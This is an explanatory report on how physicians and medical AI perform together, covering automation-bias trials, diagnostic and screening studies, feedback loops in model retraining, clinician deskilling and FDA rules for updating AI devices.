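Some physicians give a model's advice too much weight, which is called automation bias. Researchers can measure it by planting errors in the advice. Qazi and colleagues did this in a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The 44 physicians each worked on six written cases with advice from a language model. One group received correct advice on every case, and the other received advice with deliberate errors in three.

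The average diagnostic score was 84.9% with correct advice and 73.3% with the planted errors, and the adjusted difference was 14 percentage points. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, scores on those cases fell by about twice as much. All the physicians had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to check its output. The trial had no arm without AI, so it measures how much bad advice lowered scores but not whether advice that is usually right would help overall.

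Experience gives radiologists some protection against incorrect AI ratings of mammograms. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) showed 27 radiologists mammograms with a rating that supposedly came from an AI. When the rating was correct, radiologists at all levels were right about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the most experienced were right 46% of the time and the least experienced 20%. Knowable Magazine describes another form of overreliance, automation complacency, in which a radiologist trusts the software when it overlooks something, such as blood in the brain.

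Clinicians rejected most of the bad advice in the labour-ward experiment, but a plausible wrong diagnosis with a fluent explanation is much harder to spot. A hospital that tests its staff should therefore use errors its own model has made, at roughly the rate the model makes them. Physicians who know that half the advice is wrong will be more careful than they would be on the ward.

### When the model is far ahead

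In October 2026, Microsoft published results for MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents act as a panel of doctors. Instead of receiving the whole case at once, it asks questions, orders tests and debates the possibilities before it settles on a diagnosis. Physicians worked through the simulated cases in the same way. According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), the results were:

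| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

The physicians who scored 36% could use reference materials. Others who worked without them scored 22%, according to a Korean news report, 박 (2026), *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025), the first account of the system, reported that it scored up to 85% on the journal's cases, more than four times the physicians' rate. Against physicians with references, the ratio is now about 2.3 to 1, which is still a large lead.

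All the physicians were generalists working alone, but specialists or teams usually handle such hard cases. This weakens the first comparison more than the second, because generalists do see emergency patients. *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian report, adds that much of the improvement came from stronger underlying language models and that the panel improved results further. Any hospital with access to those models could therefore get part of the advantage without Microsoft's system.

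With a gap this large, a physician adds little as a second vote. If the two make errors independently, she is right and the model wrong on 0.17 × 0.36 = 6% of the hard cases, while the model is right and she is wrong on 0.83 × 0.64 = 53%. Always choosing the correct answer when they disagree would raise accuracy from 83% to 89%. But if she overrules the model in a random one in ten of these disagreements, accuracy falls from 83% to about 78%. The potential gain is slightly larger on the emergency cases, where she is right and the model wrong on 9%. If both tend to fail on the same cases, the potential gain is smaller.

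A physician should overrule the model only when she has a specific reason, such as a finding it didn't have or a fact it got wrong. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, one physician noticed that the model had incorrectly classified a patient's temperature of 99.6 °F (37.6 °C) as a fever. Physicians can make many more such corrections with real patients because they can examine the patients themselves.

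Simulated cases leave out most of the work of gathering information from a patient. Someone has already decided which symptoms to record and put the examination findings into words. A real patient may forget a symptom, describe it vaguely or refuse a test. Every journal case also ends in a diagnosis interesting enough to publish, whereas many emergency patients have nothing serious. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish what would happen to patients. Microsoft is working with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston on a study with real patients.

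### Mammography screening in Sweden

The MASAI trial randomly assigned almost 106,000 Swedish women to ordinary double reading or to screening with AI. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores up to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists saw the score and marks on suspicious areas, and decided whom to recall. The trial therefore tested the combined effect of using AI to set the number of readers and to advise them.

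| | AI-supported screening | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Gommers and colleagues published the final results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are found between a negative screening and the next one. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. This met the trial's standard for showing that screening with AI was no worse, but the difference could be due to chance. The evidence is much clearer for the 44% reduction in readings and the higher number of cancers found.

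AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer interval cancers occurred. Most of the additional cancers would therefore not have caused symptoms before the next screening. Finding them earlier may save lives, but some might never have harmed the women. Only longer follow-up can show how many were worth finding early and how many were harmless.

MASAI is strong evidence that this arrangement is safe and saves radiologists' time. It can't show complementarity, because no women had their mammograms read by the software alone. The trial used a fixed version of the software, which did not learn from the radiologists' decisions.

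### Primary care in Kenya

Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, developed AI Consult with OpenAI. The program runs in the background of the electronic patient record and uses a language model, GPT-4o, to check the clinician's notes, diagnosis and treatment. A green light means it found no problem, and a yellow light means the clinician may want to look at its comments. A red light means she must read them, but she can still keep her decision.

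In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), Korom and colleagues report on 39,849 visits to 15 clinics, where clinicians were randomly assigned to work with or without a decision support program called AI Consult. Independent physicians then reviewed the records of 5,666 visits. Clinicians with AI Consult made 32% fewer errors in taking the patient's history, 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

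These results come from ordinary care, not from cases written in advance. But the reviewers judged the records, and a program that comments on incomplete notes may improve the notes more than the care. About a week later, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that was not statistically significant. Most people who visit such clinics recover anyway, so a benefit would be hard to detect with this measure.

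The clinicians seem to have learned from the model during the study, although it did not learn from them. Those with AI Consult triggered fewer red lights over time. They also left fewer unresolved after managers encouraged them to pay attention to the program. The software had been available before this encouragement without the same effect, so a hospital that copies only the software may benefit less.

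### Other trials in care

Colonoscopy has the largest number of trials. The software marks possible polyps on the screen while the physician steers the camera and decides what to remove. Knowable Magazine cites an analysis of 43 clinical trials which concluded that physicians find more polyps with AI than without. These trials can't include a model-alone arm because the software can't steer the camera, so complementarity in the strict sense doesn't apply. It is more useful to ask whether patients later develop fewer cancers.

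A Chinese trial from 2026 measured whether a chatbot, PreA, shortened consultations. PreA questioned patients before they saw a specialist and gave the specialist a summary. The trial involved 2,069 patients and 111 specialists, who made all the decisions. Consultations were 28.7% shorter with PreA. Its developers had designed it with patients and clinicians, and this version did better than one trained on recordings of local consultations, which can also lead a model to copy clinicians' hurried habits.

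### Why pairs seldom beat the better partner

None of these trials in care had all three arms. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the broadest summary of experiments that did, a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, many of them outside medicine. People with AI did better than people alone, which agrees with MASAI and the Penda study. But on average, they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the human or the AI alone, whichever was better. They typically fell short in tasks where people had to choose between options, as in diagnosis. The combination tended to outperform both the human and the AI when the human was the better of the two, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

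The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and models have improved greatly since. The result is now more relevant to diagnosis because AI outperforms physicians more often than it did then.

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, derive the conditions for a gain, which they call synergy. Suppose a clinician first gives her own answer, then sees the model's, and never changes an answer on which both agree. Only disagreements matter then, and with yes-or-no questions one of the two must be right. The pair beats both partners exactly when two things are true:

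- When the clinician keeps her own answer against the model's, she is right more often than wrong.
- When she switches to the model's answer, the model is right more often than wrong.

When a clinician and a model disagree, the clinician may keep their own answer or switch to the model's. The pair does better than the model alone if the clinician is right more often than wrong when keeping an answer, and better than the clinician alone if the clinician is right more often than wrong when switching. In a study of knee scans, radiologists kept their answer correctly 202 times and wrongly 238 times, so they finished 36 cases behind the model. They switched correctly 46 times and wrongly 21 times, so they finished 25 cases ahead of their own first answers. They also changed a few answers on which they and the model had agreed, which altered these totals slightly.

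Campagner and colleagues applied the conditions to seven clinical datasets. The last two columns below, calculated from their counts, cover only cases where the clinician and the model disagreed.

| Task | Clinician | Model | Together | Correct advice rejected | Wrong advice accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 84% | 9% |
| Heart tracings | 59% | 70% | 66% | 59% | 14% |
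| Bleeding risk, endoscopy | 73% | 83% | 78% | 63% | 15% |
| Inflamed bowel, endoscopy | 78% | 81% | 80% | 66% | 15% |
| Ulcerative colitis, endoscopy | 83% | 80% | 84% | 66% | 22% |
| Bowel lesions, endoscopy | 77% | 73% | 80% | 23% | 36% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 19% | 10% |

Synergy occurred only in the last three datasets, where the clinicians were more accurate than the model, though by only one point for the spinal X-rays. This fits the meta-analysis. The first condition failed in all four datasets without synergy, while the second held in all seven.

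The researchers' counts suggest that clinicians in the four datasets without synergy fell behind because they rejected most of the model's correct advice. The researchers call this failure a "dominance trap", in which a strong model discourages clinicians from correcting it, but these clinicians were hardly discouraged, since they kept their correct answers against wrong advice at least 85% of the time. The endoscopists who judged bowel lesions accepted more than a third of the wrong advice and still achieved synergy, because they also accepted most of the correct advice. A test should therefore measure how often clinicians reject correct advice as well as automation bias. Reducing automation bias by making clinicians more suspicious could make the pair perform worse.

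Five of the seven datasets used a simulated AI, which the clinicians may have trusted less than a product they knew. Two of the three cases of synergy involved real systems.

To meet the first condition, a physician needs to know when the model is likely to be wrong. Nina Kottler, a radiologist quoted by Knowable Magazine, gives the example of a tool that fails on 30% of scans in which the patient moved. A radiologist who knows this can overrule the tool on blurred scans and hesitate to do so on others. Knowing only that the tool is 95% accurate doesn't help her decide when to overrule it.

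The hospital with 200 validation X-rays could check the conditions itself by having a radiologist answer before and after she sees the model's opinion. But if they disagree on 30 images and she keeps her answer on 15, being right on nine of those would prove little, because the 95% confidence interval for her success rate runs from 32% to 84%. To tell a true rate of 60% from 50%, the hospital would need about 190 cases in which she kept her answer, or roughly 2,500 X-rays. It would need far fewer if it first ran the model on its archive and then gave her the images on which the model and the original radiologist had disagreed, mixed with others so that she couldn't tell which were which.

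## Keeping the system sound once physicians use it

Suppose a hospital's pneumonia model is wrong on 10% of X-rays, and the radiologists who review its answers correct 60% of those errors. Of every 1,000 X-rays, 60 get a corrected label and 40 keep the model's wrong label. If the hospital retrains the model on these labels, 4% of them will train it to repeat its own errors. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) uses the term "model feedback loop" for training data that depend on a model's earlier predictions.

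Radiologists working without the model might make more than 40 errors. But their errors differ from person to person and partly cancel out in training, whereas the 40 remaining errors all come from the model's weaknesses.

The same labels make the model look better than it is. It appears wrong only on the 60 X-rays that the radiologists corrected, so its measured error rate is 6%. If the radiologists come to trust it and correct only 30% of its errors, the measured rate falls to 3%, although the model has not changed. A new model that read every X-ray correctly would then have a measured error rate of 7%, so the hospital would keep the old one.

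### Warnings that change the outcome

A model that predicts deaths learns from earlier patients' outcomes, and a useful warning changes what happens to later patients. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* that clinicians who act on an imperfect model's predictions alter the outcomes in future data.

Suppose 40% of a group of patients die without extra treatment. Clinicians give the treatment if a model puts the risk of death at 25% or more, and it halves the death rate to 20%. A model retrained on the latest year's data then estimates the risk at 20%, which is below the threshold, so clinicians stop the extra treatment. The death rate returns to 40%, and the next retrained model puts the risk above the threshold again.

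The result is different if clinicians respond more gradually. Suppose they give more care as the predicted risk rises, and this care lowers the actual death rate by one point for every two points of predicted risk.

| Year | Predicted risk, all-or-nothing treatment | Deaths | Predicted risk, gradual treatment | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| 2 | 20% | 40% | 20% | 30% |
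| 3 | 40% | 20% | 30% | 25% |
| 4 | 20% | 40% | 25% | 27.5% |

With gradual treatment, the predictions settle at 26.7%, where they match the death rate. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) describes the general result that retraining reaches such a fixed point if the model's influence on the data is small. The settled prediction is accurate but easy to misread, because 40% of these patients would die without the extra care it prompts.

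Keeping the older data delays the loss of warnings. If the hospital with all-or-nothing treatment trains on every year's data, including one year from before the model was in use, the predicted risk falls slowly, from 40% to 30%, 26.7% and 25%, and the warnings stop in the fifth year instead of the second. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) likewise cites a study of feedback loops in which retraining on the full history was more robust than updating with recent data alone.

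The loop can also confirm a bad prediction. If a model wrongly predicts that a patient will die, and the patient dies because physicians stop intensive treatment, the prediction looks correct in the data. *MLHOps* (2023), a review of running such models in hospitals, warns that retraining can amplify errors and lead to more false positives.

Most of the evidence comes from simulations. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* cites one, based on 130,000 intensive care admissions, in which a model's predictions became less valid over time because the model changed care. The problem also arises in practice. According to *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission*, family doctors in Scotland already see the risk scores from version 3 of a national tool and may act on them, which complicates the development of version 4.

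Clinicians' trust in a model can also delay the discovery that the model is getting worse. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) simulated clinicians who ignored the model, treated patients in proportion to their predicted risk, or treated nearly everyone above 50% risk and almost nobody below it. In one scenario, greater trust made detection much slower because the patients left to monitor were those whose risk had changed least. In another, it made little difference, so a hospital can't assume either result.

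### Whether physicians lose skill

The quality of blind readings and corrections depends on the physicians who provide them, and physicians may get worse at a task that software usually helps them with. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where physicians look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that introduced polyp-detection software in late 2021. The software was on or off depending on the date.

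The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. The share in which the endoscopist found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the fall remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

The study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The centres did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the first. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long endoscopists spent inspecting the bowel, so they couldn't check whether the extra work had made them hurry.

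Chance may have contributed too. The rate fell most at the centres where it had started highest, as it would if those starting rates had been unusually high by luck. It fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five female endoscopists and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy hardly changed.

Even with AI, the endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, down from 28.4% before they first used it. They may have lost skill that the software only partly made up for, but a change in patients or workload could also explain the drop. If the skill loss is real, it also affects how to interpret colonoscopy trials. Comparing 25.3% with the 22.4% they found without AI after its introduction makes AI look helpful, even though both rates are below the original 28.4%.

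A Norwegian trial found no such loss (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, June 2026). Thirteen endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
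| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate changed significantly between the first and last phases. But the confidence interval for the experienced group includes a fall of about five points, almost as large as the Polish one. The inexperienced endoscopists also had more than a year of extra practice by the last phase, which could hide a loss.

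Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two results may be compatible. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so any loss may be temporary. They also cite a three-year study by Okumura and others in which detection without AI did not decline, although practice over three years could again have hidden a loss. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study. Budzyń and two co-authors call their study hypothesis-generating. The possible loss of skill is reason enough to measure physicians' unaided performance, but does not yet justify withholding software that helps patients.

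### Getting data the model hasn't influenced

The simplest protection against echoed labels is a blind reading, in which the radiologist records an answer before seeing the model's. Doing this for every X-ray would give up any benefit of showing the advice first, such as the one Everett and colleagues found. Using blind readings only for a random audit sample gives up less of that benefit. Each day, the hospital randomly selects some X-rays, whatever the model's output, and gives them to a radiologist who can't see that output. The sample must include cases the model normally handles alone.

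If the hospital takes 1,000 X-rays a day and audits 50, a radiologist working at the speed of those in the CheXNeXt study would need about 28 minutes a day to read them. After 30 days the hospital will have 1,500 readings, enough to measure a 10% error rate with a standard error of 0.8 percentage points. Measuring the error rate for rare diseases will take longer.

The auditing radiologist also makes mistakes. If she is wrong on 15% of X-rays and the model on 10%, with independent errors, their readings will differ on about 11 of the 50. The hospital needs further readings of those 11 to find out which reading was correct, and this can take longer than the audit.

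Biopsies and follow-up avoid the need for another opinion, but which patients get them can also depend on the model. If physicians mainly biopsy patients the model flags, the cancers it misses rarely enter the data.

If a model predicts deaths, a hospital could hide its warnings for a random group of patients to see what happens without the warnings. In the example with a 40% death rate, hiding the warning for ten of every 100 patients would cause two more deaths. A hospital could justify this only while nobody knew whether the warnings helped, as in a randomised trial.

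It can always keep a record of who saw what. For each case, the record should include:

- the version of the model and its output;
- whether and when the clinician saw the output;
- the clinician's answer before and after seeing it;
- the treatment that followed.

The hospital can then test new models only on labels that clinicians gave before seeing any advice, and separate treated from untreated patients when it retrains a prediction model. This takes little storage, but it doesn't remove confounding, and someone has to connect the systems that hold the images, predictions and treatments.

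In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend protecting clinicians' skills by measuring performance with and without AI separately and scheduling periods of work or simulation with the software off. But if AI caused the whole improvement among inexperienced endoscopists in Norway, switching it off during real procedures would mean missing polyps of 5 mm or more in about eight of every 100 patients. Simulation avoids this but takes staff time.

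Nobody has shown how much unaided practice physicians need to keep their skills. The Polish endoscopists did 47% of their colonoscopies without AI after its introduction, far more than most hospitals would schedule, and their detection rate still fell. Either that much practice doesn't prevent skill loss, or the rate fell for another reason.

### Deciding when to update

A hospital could avoid the retraining loops by never updating its model, but the model would fall behind changes in patients and practice. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* estimated the resulting loss of accuracy for a model that predicts which emergency patients will need a bed. Over six simulated years, the unchanged model was right 83.0% of the time, while a version retrained every six months was right 85.9% of the time. Retraining every three months did no better,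 at 85.7%.

Updating a model carries its own risk, because a new version can score higher by chance. If a team trains ten candidates that are all exactly as good as the current model, the current model will score highest on a validation set only about one time in 11, so the team will usually replace it for no benefit. *BRIDGE* (2026) calls such an update a false improvement and proposes an acceptance test to block it.

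An update can also change which patients get attention. *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?* (2026) simulated updates with data from two American academic centres. The added data that mattered were laboratory results. The updated models ranked patients' risk in a different order and missed some alerts, but the study did not test whether this would harm anyone. Before switching, a hospital can run both versions on the same recent patients and have clinicians review those who would lose an alert.

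*High Time for Pathology AI* recommends finding the cause of a decline in the model's performance before retraining it. If a new scanner produces darker images, for example, correcting the brightness may be enough. It also recommends that every update have a named approver, a version record and a plan for returning to the old model.

### How American rules handle a changing model

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices, including many AI programs, before companies can sell them. A manufacturer must generally apply again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, which would slow regular retraining. To avoid this, the manufacturer can describe planned changes in a predetermined change control plan. Once the FDA has authorised the plan together with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without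 a new application.

The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) asks for three parts. For a pneumonia model, they might look like this:

- **Description of modifications:** The manufacturer lists the planned changes and the performance it expects, such as retraining the model to read images from two new types of scanner.
- **Modification protocol:** The manufacturer explains how it will manage data, retrain the model, evaluate it and release the update. It sets the pass marks beforehand, such as at least 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity on each scanner.
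- **Impact assessment:** The manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks and explains how it will limit the risks, such as an update that improves results on new scanners but worsens them on old ones.

The test data should be independent of the training data and generally come from different sites. A manufacturer would benefit from including blind readings in the protocol, because an update can pass every test if the test labels repeat the old model's outputs.

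Releasing a retrained model that misses a pass mark would violate the plan. The FDA could then treat the device as adulterated and misbranded, and seize it or go to court. A significant change outside the plan will probably need a new application. The FDA also recommends that the label describe the plan and updates that affect how people use the device, so a radiologist can learn that a familiar model now behaves differently.

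The FDA reissued this guidance in August 2025, and it remains in force as nonbinding recommendations. Companies are still learning to use it. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reported that FDA official Jessica Paulsen told a 2025 conference that some companies kept proposing plans for changes that needed no application.

Other rules are unfinished. In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance on managing AI devices throughout their use. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to assess generative AI devices and monitor them after sale. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that in October the agency made completing the 2025 guidance a priority for the next 12 months, along with a first draft on generative AI.

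Other countries are moving in a similar direction. Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans* describes final guidance from an international forum of device regulators. The guidance covers all medical software and assumes that planned changes won't alter a product's intended use. Australia has published its own draft guidance.

Plans of this type suit a company that sells the same device to many hospitals better than a hospital that builds a model for its own patients and retrains it on their records. Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, wants Congress to create separate rules for models that academic medical centres develop and use themselves, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*. He opposes either regulating these models as commercial devices or leaving them unregulated.
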